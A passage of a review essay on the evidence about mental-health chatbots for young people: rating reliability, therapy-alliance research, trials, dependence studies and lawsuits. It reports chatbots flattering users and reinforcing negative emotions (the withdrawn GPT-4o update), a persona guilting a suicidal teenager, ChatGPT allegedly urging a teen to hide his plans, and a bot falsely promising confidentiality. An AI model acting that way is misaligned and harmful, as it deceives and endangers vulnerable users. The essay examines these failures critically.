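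An earlier study, *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* (Sobowale and Humphrey, 2025), found a smaller gap when it tested four therapy chatbots from OpenAI's GPT Store. Scores for therapeutic alliance and boundaries ranged from 0.75 to 1, and scores for risk from 0.67 to 0.75. The alliance score combines rapport with a safety property, since it includes whether the chatbot makes clear that it is not a friend or partner, so a chatbot could lose marks for being too affectionate.

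Safety can also score higher than empathy. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, clinical experts read 48 sessions between a chatbot and artificial users. They rated the chatbot an average of 5.90 out of 6 for the safety of its messages, 4.81 for empathy and 4.12 for rapport. But no artificial user explicitly disclosed suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot's crisis procedure never started. The high safety score shows that the chatbot said little that was harmful in ordinary sessions. Tests in which simulated teenagers do reveal danger, such as the one by Mock and colleagues, measure something quite different, though it is also called safety.

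### How well experts agree about safety

Clinicians' judgements are the usual standard for these safety scores, but clinicians often disagree. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 replies from four language models. After a 90-minute training session, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

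The researchers measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between replies. It is 1 if raters agree perfectly. The values were 0.087 for boundaries, 0.186 for the severity of possible harm, 0.204 for empathy and 0.295, the highest, for active listening.

In interviews, the psychiatrists disagreed about what made a reply safe. One gave 92% of the replies a score of 2 for boundaries because those replies did not explicitly remind users that they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A third worried that a safe reply could be so cold that "the person closes the chat and doesn't try again". More training could not settle this, because the psychiatrists understood the instructions but disagreed about what a chatbot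 should do.

The psychiatrists' disagreement also affects how closely empathy and safety appear to be related. The correlation between empathy and boundary scores was 0.90 for one psychiatrist, 0.40 for another and 0.05 for the third. At 0.90, the two scores reflect almost a single overall impression. The third psychiatrist gave nearly every reply the same boundary score, which left almost no variation for empathy scores to correlate with. A study that used only one of the three could have concluded that empathy and good boundaries nearly always go together, or that they are unrelated, depending on which psychiatrist it used.

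The study probably makes agreement look somewhat worse than it was, because an intraclass correlation is low not only when raters disagree but also when the replies differ little. The psychiatrists' scores were on average 0.60 points from their shared mean for replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts and 0.46 points for replies about ADHD, a real but modest difference. Jafari and colleagues write that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, although their table has a slightly higher figure for replies that might reinforce hallucinations. They also describe their harm scale in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether the highest scores went to the safest replies or the most dangerous ones.

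Other studies report better agreement on narrower questions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement on specific criteria for replies to users with psychosis, though its raters were not clinical experts. Sobowale and colleagues raised agreement on their mostly yes-or-no questions from 0.60 to 0.81 (Krippendorff's alpha) by training the raters and clarifying the instructions. People can probably agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked about a suicide plan than on how much harm its reply might do.

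Unreliable ratings also hide real relationships. If two sets of ratings contain independent errors, the correlation that researchers observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

A weak correlation between users' and clinicians' ratings would be poor evidence that users can't judge safety, unless the clinicians had agreed well with one another. Suppose users' ratings had no error and their true correlation with the severity of harm were 0.5. With one psychiatrist's ratings, at a reliability of 0.186, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.22. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the reliability to 0.406 and the observed correlation to about 0.32.

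### Young people's ratings beside professionals'

*ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* (Skjuve, Følstad and Brandtzaeg, 2026) is the closest comparison that includes minors. Its participants were 123 Norwegians aged 16 to 20 (median 17) and 31 health professionals from ung.no, the government-funded advice website. They rated ChatGPT's and professionals' answers to real questions on the same four qualities as in the experiment by Brandtzaeg and colleagues, but this time without knowing who had written each answer.

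The two groups gave similar ratings for acknowledgement of feelings, clarity and usefulness. The young people rated ChatGPT's answers above the human-written ones for relevance and usefulness, and liked their clear, practical advice. The professionals had no strong preference between the two sources and more often criticised answers as too detailed or lacking in empathy. Loyalty or habit may explain some of this difference, because the professionals wrote for the website that had supplied the human answers. Most of them had also never used ChatGPT or Snapchat's My AI.

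This study can't establish whether young people's ratings predict safety, because the professionals used the same four scales as the young people and did not score safety. The researchers had again excluded suicidal thoughts and other highly sensitive topics, so agreement about ordinary questions doesn't show that the two groups would agree about dangerous ones. The ChatGPT answers again date from May 2023.

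Comparisons not focused on minors suggest that users and experts may agree about empathy but differ about quality. Skjuve and colleagues describe a study of sleep advice in which members of the public rated ChatGPT more empathetic and more helpful than sleep specialists. Professionals also rated ChatGPT higher for empathy, but found the specialists' answers more helpful. Agreement on empathy is uncertain too, because *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* notes that professionals and people receiving care have rated empathy differently in other research.

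Asking users whether they feel safe does not establish whether a chatbot is safe. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had talked to a chatbot about a break-up rated it 6.26 out of 7 for empathy and support, compared with 4.78 among people who had only completed a survey in an app. The safety ratings were much closer, at 6.04 and 5.80. Users evidently distinguish between feeling cared for and feeling safe. But almost everyone felt safe, and a person who never sends a suicidal message can feel safe with a chatbot that would miss one.

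No published study appears to have asked minors to rate their own chatbot conversations and then had clinicians score the same conversations for safety. The August 2026 review of youth suicide risk found no evaluation of real conversations between young people and chatbots.

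## Trials and outcome studies of chatbot support

Outcome studies measure whether people get better over time, which neither ratings nor simulated conversations can show. They also give the best reason to take perceived empathy seriously, because clients who feel understood by a human therapist tend to improve more. If the same is true of chatbots, a young person's sense of being cared for would be a modest sign that the chatbot is helping, even if it is a poor sign of how the chatbot would handle a crisis.

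### Empathy and alliance in human therapy

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between a therapist's empathy and the client's outcome. Squaring that correlation shows that empathy accounted for about 8% of the differences in how clients fared. Ratings of empathy by clients, therapists or observers predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately the therapist had understood the client, which makes it harder to dismiss perceived empathy as superficial.

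Research on the working alliance has produced similar results. The alliance is the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Clients usually rate it by questionnaire. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients and also found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome. *Meta-analysis of the prospective relation between alliance and outcome* (2018) and the larger *A three-level meta-analysis on the alliance-outcome association* (2023) both found a weaker link among young people.

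| Measured in therapy | Studies or samples pooled | Correlation with outcome | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist's empathy | 82 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Alliance with adults | 295 | 0.28 | 8% |
| Alliance with children and adolescents, 2018 | 28 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Alliance with children and adolescents, 2023 | 99 | 0.17 | 3% |

If we pick two adult clients at random, the one with the stronger alliance has the better outcome about 59% of the time, by the formula applied earlier to teachers' ratings. For young clients, the 2023 correlation of 0.17 gives 55%. *The impact of working alliance in managing youth anxiety and depression* reports that 24 of 27 studies of people aged 14 to 24 found a positive link. That tally doesn't measure how strong the link is, though it sounds more impressive than a correlation of 0.17.

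Researchers can't ethically assign patients to a bad alliance, so, as with patient satisfaction, no experiment has settled whether a good one causes improvement. Clients who start to recover may then think better of their therapist. Flückiger, Willutzki and colleagues (2024), in *Psychotherapy Works*, describe an analysis of individual clients from 17 studies in which alliance and symptoms seemed to influence each other early in therapy. A better alliance predicted fewer symptoms in later sessions, and fewer symptoms predicted a better alliance.

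Two other explanations for the correlation have less support. Clients with milder problems may both get on better with therapists and recover faster, but adjusting for such differences lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22 in the 66 studies that reported both figures. Cheerful clients may simply give high marks to everything, but Flückiger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22 when independent observers rated outcomes, close to the 0.25 when clients rated their own. Researchers can only adjust for what they have measured, but it seems likely that a good alliance helps somewhat.

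This evidence is less relevant to safety. The correlation was only 0.17 for risk behaviours, and nearly all the studies that measured them were about addiction, so even that figure is weak evidence about suicide. Most of the therapists in these studies had also trained in professions that teach them to ask about danger. A client takes little risk in choosing the warmest of several competent therapists, but some chatbots may miss a suicide risk altogether, so a user who chooses the warmest one cannot assume it is safe.

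It is also unclear what a chatbot should copy from an empathic therapist. The obvious candidate is empathic reflection, restating what the client seems to mean or feel. DOCTOR imitated this by rearranging the user's words. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples and found a correlation of 0.02 between therapists' use of reflections and measures of their effectiveness. The studies counted reflections without judging their quality, and many concerned substance misuse.

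The quality of reflections probably matters more than their number. In one transcript that Elliott and colleagues analyse, a therapist guesses wrongly at why a client feels like a failure. The client sighs, stays silent for almost nine seconds and then says "no". A good therapist would have noticed the sigh and corrected the guess, but a chatbot that receives only typed text could not hear it. Sympathetic sentences are easy to automate, but on this evidence they aren't the part of empathy that helps clients.

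### Bonds with Woebot and Wysa

In 2021, researchers at the company behind the therapy app Woebot published alliance scores from about 36,000 users. Within days of starting, users rated their bond with the program at 3.8 out of 5 on average, close to published scores for human therapists. A study of Wysa, another therapy app, found similar scores the following year. Both apps were largely scripted at the time, so a strong bond did not require a modern language model.

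*A bridge, not a destination* points out that alliance scores for chatbots may reflect qualities that users project onto the system, which is close to a definition of the ELIZA effect. Even if the projection is harmless, a score equal to a therapist's doesn't show that the bond serves the same function. A therapist's score depends partly on negotiation, including disagreement about what the client needs. A program that accepts whatever the user wants to talk about could get the same score without any negotiation.

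To find out whether alliance predicts benefit from chatbots, researchers have to measure both in the same users. Flückiger and colleagues report a correlation of 0.275 between alliance and outcome for therapy delivered by internet, email, video or phone, but the 18 articles behind that figure were about online therapy programs and remote contact with therapists, not chatbots.

In the Belgian survey *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, people with higher chatbot alliance scores also used chatbots for their mental health more often (a rank correlation of 0.26). In a clinic, a client who keeps appointments is usually doing what the treatment requires. But frequent use of a chatbot that is available all night could mean either that it helps or that the user is starting to depend on it, and researchers can't tell which from the alliance score.

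### The Sussex analysis

The claim that emotional closeness makes chatbots work better received wide publicity in December 2025. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) announced University of Sussex research based on feedback from 4,000 Wysa users. The researchers described a loop in which users share something personal, feel grateful, safe and free from judgement, and then notice changes such as more confidence or energy. As the loop repeats, users start to call the app a friend, a companion, a therapist or occasionally a partner.

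The description is plausible and fits the earlier argument that feeling understood encourages disclosure. But it is weak evidence that closeness causes benefit, because reports of both appear to come from the same users' comments. Someone who is pleased with an app will tend to write that it is like a friend and that it helped, while someone who got nothing from it may write neither, or not comment at all. Closeness and benefit would then be correlated in the comments even if feeling close to the app had no effect on anyone's health.

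Unlike users' comments alone, the human studies with independent observers could partly rule out this problem. A better test would measure the bond in the first week and have a clinician who had not seen the bond scores judge the change in symptoms some weeks later. It would also include people who stopped using the app.

The Sussex researchers were more cautious than the headline. One of them, Runyu Shi, warned that people using general-purpose AI could get stuck in a "self-fulfilling loop" in which nobody challenges their dangerous perceptions. The intimacy that encourages users to confide could therefore also strengthen a harmful belief, and users might give enthusiastic feedback in either case.

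### MYLO against ELIZA

Trials that compare two chatbots can show whether the one people prefer also helps them more. Researchers in Britain have run several that compare MYLO (Manage Your Life Online) with ELIZA, which Weizenbaum wrote more than 40 years earlier. MYLO is a rule-based program that asks open questions about a problem and gives no advice.

*Manage Your Life Online* (Bird, Mansell and colleagues, 2018) randomly assigned 171 students and university staff, with an average age of about 22, to a single session with one of the two chatbots. *Usability, Acceptability, and Effectiveness of Web-Based Conversational Agents to Facilitate Problem Solving* (Bennion, Hardy and colleagues, 2020) did the same with 112 older adults. Participants rated how distressing their problem was on a scale from 0 to 10.

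| Average distress about the problem | MYLO, students and staff | ELIZA, students and staff | MYLO, older adults | ELIZA, older adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 6.42 | 6.34 | 6.17 | 6.02 |
| Straight after | 5.12 | 5.47 | 3.68 | 4.45 |
| Two weeks later | 4.29 | 4.78 | 3.21 | 4.23 |

Both groups found MYLO significantly more helpful than ELIZA. Among the students and staff, distress did not fall significantly more with MYLO. After two weeks, the older adults who used MYLO were about one point less distressed than those who used ELIZA, a borderline result, but the two programs did not differ in how far people felt the problem had been resolved. *Manage Your Life Online (MYLO)* (2013), the first pilot, with 48 students, had also found MYLO more helpful but found no difference in depression, anxiety or stress.

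The older adults rated ELIZA only 1.43 out of 10 for helpfulness, yet their distress fell by about a quarter during the session. Typing out a problem may help no matter who or what replies. Or people may volunteer for such studies when a problem is at its worst and would soon have felt better anyway. Neither trial had an untreated group, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. In the student trial, only 67 of the 171 participants completed the two-week follow-up, and the figures in the table were calculated as if the others had not changed.

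*An Artificial Therapist (Manage Your Life Online) to Support the Mental Health of Youth* (Wrightson-Hester, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes how young people later helped to redesign MYLO as a phone app. *A Rule-Based Conversational Agent for Mental Health and Well-Being in Young People* (2025) followed 24 Western Australians aged 16 to 24 who used a revised version for four weeks. Half of them were 16 or 17. Users rated 14 of their 90 conversations as helpful and 37 as unhelpful. Even so, among the 13 who finished, distress about their problems fell by an average of 3.8 points on a 20-point scale, a large change.

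Users disliked MYLO but still improved, which is the reverse of the usual worry that users will like a chatbot that doesn't help them. The study had no control group, so it is unclear whether MYLO caused the improvement. The researchers also stored conversation ratings separately from symptom scores, so they couldn't check whether users who found MYLO helpful improved more.

Users' ratings of a chatbot also depend on what they compare it with. The first test of MYLO took place in autumn 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and the second a year later. Participants in the second test rated MYLO as more of a hindrance (2.49 out of 5, compared with 1.76 in the first), and six of the 13 interviewed mentioned programs such as ChatGPT. The second group was also less willing to recommend MYLO, though distress fell in both groups. The groups were small, and the researchers had changed the program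 between tests. But the arrival of a more fluent chatbot may make an existing one less impressive without making it any less useful or safe.

### The Therabot trial

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports the best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Dartmouth's Therabot. The researchers used social media advertisements to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, then randomly assigned them to use Therabot or join a waiting list. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) puts the trial at 106 people, but that is the number who received the chatbot.

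Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that, for all three conditions, symptoms fell more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list. According to the trial's report in NEJM AI, depression scores fell after eight weeks by an average of 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points among people on the waiting list, on a scale that runs to 27. More than half of the users' improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot, but the remaining 3.7 points are still a worthwhile gain.

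Participants also rated their alliance with Therabot about as highly as patients in other studies rate human therapists. The trial wasn't designed to test whether this bond produced the improvement. People on the waiting list had no chatbot, so the two groups differed in everything Therabot offered, including the exercises, attention and daily reminders as well as the bond. Being told to wait may also discourage people, which would make any treatment look better.

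*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* compared a chatbot built around a brief form of talking therapy with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention. Over three weeks, depressive symptoms fell significantly more in both chatbot groups than in the group without a chatbot. This suggests that some of the benefit may come from things the two chatbots have in common, possibly warmth, practical advice or the chance to put a problem into words, but it doesn't establish that they are equally good.

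Staff supervised Therabot by reading its messages after it had sent them and contacting participants when necessary. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written, such as medical advice. These 28 interventions occurred among 106 users, and some may have involved the same person. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. A company could sell the same program without the clinicians and accurately quote the trial's symptom results and alliance scores, even though the trial had not tested the program unsupervised.

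Therabot's participants were all adults. The MYLO studies included some people aged 16 and 17, but their samples were too small or too mixed to show how well a chatbot works for that age group. Alliance predicts outcome less strongly in young people's therapy than in adults', so the adult results may not apply to young people.

### Attachment and loneliness over longer use

Most of these studies ended within a few weeks, and some encouraged participants to keep talking. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, for example, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people incentives to use a company's prototype for about an hour a week over two weeks. This is a sensible way to find out what early users think of a product, but researchers who reward people for using a chatbot can't learn whether those people would have trouble stopping.

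In a four-week trial in 2025, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI directly studied dependence on ChatGPT. They randomly assigned 981 adults to use it by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants reported their loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, how emotionally dependent they were on the chatbot and whether their use had become a problem.

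People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. Those who trusted it more also tended to end up more emotionally dependent on it. Trust was, if anything, a warning sign in this trial, though a parent might find a child's trust in a chatbot reassuring. However, the researchers did not assign the amount of use or trust, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than resulting from that use.

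The effects of the randomly assigned conditions are better evidence of cause, but they were mixed. Voice seemed to protect against loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent, so more intimate conversations don't necessarily create more dependence. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one made people better or worse off.

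Later trials led by Hannah Rose Kirk varied a chatbot's friendliness by adjusting a language model internally to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The trials included more than 3,500 people, some of whom were studied for a month. A moderately relationship-seeking version appealed to people most and increased signs of attachment, but a month of conversations had no detectable benefit for their psychological and social health.

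Here, greater liking and attachment did not bring the improvement in well-being that would be expected from a stronger alliance in human therapy. This limits how far findings from human therapy apply to chatbots. The difference may be that therapy has goals. A therapist and client who get on well use the relationship to work on a problem, and most therapists expect the client to leave eventually. A model that encourages a relationship for its own sake gives the user a bond without the rest of the alliance. Tests with simulated teenagers have found the same weakness in chatbots that encourage dependence, but only trials of this kind can show how it affects real people.

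### Why an effective chatbot can still be unsafe

Average symptom scores can hide serious harm to a few people, just as average ratings can hide rare failures. If 990 of 1,000 users improve by 4 points on a depression scale and the other 10 get worse by 10, the average improvement is still 3.86 points, which most trials would report as a success. Among the 13 young people who completed the MYLO study, depression scores fell by an average of 1.85 points, but one person's score rose by 6, more than measurement error could easily explain.

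Trials also tend to leave out the people for whom safety matters most. The MYLO study excluded anyone with severe depressive symptoms or frequent suicidal thoughts, which was responsible for an experimental program. The researchers had also added a feature that reminded users of a crisis line when it detected signs of suicide or self-harm, but excluding these users gave it few chances to fail. The researchers could do little to check how it had performed, because only four participants agreed to let them read their conversations.

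Trials can also miss harm to people who drop out. Eleven of the 24 MYLO participants did not finish, and only one of those 11 completed the survey about harmful effects. One participant who did respond wrote that using MYLO when anxious or depressed "made the problems worse" because it gave no advice, and that they had needed other support to compensate. Someone who had a worse experience might not have responded.

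A small trial can miss rare harms even with perfect follow-up. If none of n participants suffers a particular harm, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which would be 2.8% for a trial with 106 users, like the Therabot trial. A trial of that size could miss a harm that affects one user in 50. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 users without a case, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Trials that large are rare in mental health.

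The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised these problems with its Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025. At the time, it had not authorised any mental health device based on generative AI. It asked the committee what evidence a company should provide before release, including which outcomes to measure, what to compare the chatbot with and how long to follow patients. It also asked how companies should monitor chatbots and report adverse events after release. The committee first discussed a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with depression, then non-prescription products and versions for children and adolescents.

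Monitoring after release is the only practical way to detect very rare harm, but what it detects depends on what companies record. Complaints would miss a teenager who never realised that the chatbot had overlooked a warning sign, and symptom questionnaires would miss anyone who stopped filling them in. Companies would also have to sample conversations that contain signs of risk, record whether the chatbot responded properly, and try to find out what happened to users who suddenly stopped. The Therabot researchers could do much of this because they had only about a hundred users, and had staff to read the messages. A product with millions of users would need to automate most of that reading, and clinicians would still have to check for anything the automated system missed.

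## Deployed products and case reports

Most evidence about how chatbots fail once millions of people use them comes from companies and lawsuits, so much of it is one-sided. The most informative case for judging user approval is a ChatGPT update that users liked but OpenAI withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version tried to please users by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. Staff recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI accepted that such behaviour raises safety concerns, including about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

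Users' approval influenced the update in two ways, the first of which was through training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to write replies like those that scored well. OpenAI's scores combine several signals, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It still considers this signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that its combined changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

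Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of people using the old one. Users seemed to like the new version. The results of the company's automated tests generally looked good too, but none of the tests it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later described this as "the wrong call".

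This is good evidence that a company can't rely on user approval to detect safety problems. An A/B test compares versions directly, which most user surveys don't do, and its result was still wrong. The result also fits the experiments in which people preferred flattering advice. But the test compared only one pair of versions, and OpenAI didn't publish the ratings. The case also doesn't show that expert testers' unease is a reliable sign of a problem, because OpenAI doesn't report how often they feel uneasy about harmless updates.

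The causes are less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment", and the update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs data, which would be needed to isolate that data's effect. A thumbs-up also doesn't measure perceived empathy, since a user may give one for working code. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more generally that trying to be useful or supportive can have "unintended side effects".

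### How many ChatGPT users show signs of danger

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how often users show signs of suicidal planning, emotional reliance or severe mental illness. It also reported how much an October update to GPT-5 had improved ChatGPT's replies.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance | Psychosis, mania and similar |
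|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.15% | 0.15% | 0.07% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Estimated fall in inadequate replies, real use | 65% | About 80% | 65% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | 52% | 42% | 39% |
| Automated test score, August GPT-5 | 77% | 50% | 27% |
| Automated test score, October GPT-5 | 91% | 97% | 92% |

OpenAI had reported more than 700 million weekly users that August, so 0.15% is about a million people a week. The company gave no separate figure for minors. Its suicide estimate counts users who gave explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out teenagers who only hint at suicide. OpenAI also warns that these conversations are so rare that small changes in method could greatly alter the estimates.

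The three measures of improvement don't agree well. In the automated test of emotional reliance, the failure rate fell from 50% to 3%, a drop of 94%, while clinicians found a drop of only 42%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, whereas the automated test compared it with the August version of GPT-5. That should have made the clinicians' figure larger, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. But the automated test probably overstates the improvement, perhaps because OpenAI trained the model towards the same written guidelines that the test applies.

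The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies, which is only fair agreement, since two people tossing coins would agree on 50%. Some tests also had less room for improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a separate score for self-harm intent, which rose from 0.874 to 0.933, so about half of the failures remained.

For real use, OpenAI published only the percentage reductions, not the failure rates. If, hypothetically, ChatGPT had replied inadequately to 3% of a million at-risk people each week, a 65% reduction would still leave about 10,000 people a week with an inadequate reply. The actual number could be much higher or lower. The reductions are encouraging, but a parent can't use them to work out how likely ChatGPT is to fail a particular child.

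### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI persona based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. The New York Times reported that Sewell wrote in his journal that he felt happier, more connected to the persona and in love with her. According to the newspaper, he, like Weizenbaum's secretary, knew he was talking to a program, and a notice above the chat stated that everything the characters said was made up.

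When Sewell mentioned suicidal thoughts, the persona told him not to talk like that and said it would die if it lost him. The reply was affectionate and objected to suicide, but it also made him responsible for the persona's survival. Garcia says the chatbot never told him to get help from a human. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he came home right then, and the persona encouraged him to. He may have meant death by "home", and the model may have treated the word as part of the story, much as some chatbots in Clark's test accepted a girl's wish to join them in eternity.

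Character.AI said it was heartbroken and announced new safety measures, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line. In court, the company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output. A federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in May 2025. At that stage a court assumes that the allegations are true, so the judge did not decide whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case, along with several brought by other families, on undisclosed terms, so the evidence will not be tested at trial.

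### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide the following April. His parents' complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), draws extensively on his chat history. It alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant over thousands of chats, and that he believed he had formed a genuine emotional bond with it. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see. It claimed to have seen everything and added, "And I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

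The Raines also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, sometimes with crisis resources. According to them, he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep the evidence hidden and let their chat be the place where someone really saw him. If they quote the chat accurately, ChatGPT discouraged a step that might have brought help, in words that might have made him feel especially well understood.

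OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot told him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that the company also said Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

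Both sides' descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times in thousands of chats and still given dangerous replies in between. A test that only counted referrals would miss those replies. OpenAI's reported defence concerns what caused Adam's death and what the full record shows, rather than whether the quoted messages are real. If they are real, Adam felt closely understood by a system that was seriously failing him, whether or not it caused his death. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged more generally that its systems sometimes "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations" and listed long conversations among the problems it was working on.

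### Other lawsuits against OpenAI

Seven more suits followed in November 2025. One concerned Amaurie Lacey, a 17-year-old who had begun using ChatGPT for help, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026, a San Francisco Superior Court judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases, although the Raines objected (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026).

In their motion to coordinate the ChatGPT product liability cases, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to convey "human-like empathy", then list its "lack of empathy" among the dangers to vulnerable users. Both claims can be true if the first is about how ChatGPT sounds and the second is about what it does for a user in trouble. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy published the motion in *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) and cautioned that it is "a partisan presentation".

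By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A recent one concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, introduced dark ideas without being asked, and romanticised death after Mathias began expressing suicidal thoughts. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father believes the chats convinced Mathias that someone with his character was "going to suffer".

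Mathias used ChatGPT for schoolwork and photo captions, and his father told reporters, "We felt that our son is totally safe." He died six months after OpenAI announced its improved model. A single case can't disprove the 65% reduction in inadequate replies that OpenAI claimed, because the company never claimed to have eliminated them.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from the stricter rules of product liability. The families argue that it is a product with a defective design. No court has yet found that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths, and the litigation may last for years. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that in July the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits.

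Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. The states also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policy. The suits are pending, and the claim that OpenAI intended to manipulate users will be hard to settle without the company's internal records.

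### A promise of privacy

Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, after lawsuits and pressure from regulators. This removed a risk that better crisis detection alone would have left in place, because a companion can encourage dependence even when no one mentions suicide.

The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026) and put its assets up for sale, which raised the question of what would happen to users' private conversations. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which one of the company's chatbots posed as a therapist and promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia quoted this promise in a court filing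 about the sale. A user could have found the chatbot warm and trustworthy even though it could not keep that promise.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the platform, at more than $32 million. The buyer will receive adult users' accounts and chat histories so that the service can continue, but no accounts or associated data of users under 18, which is a better outcome for minors than it might have been. Character.AI rejects reports that it is selling user data to a data buyer. The court still has to approve the sale, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

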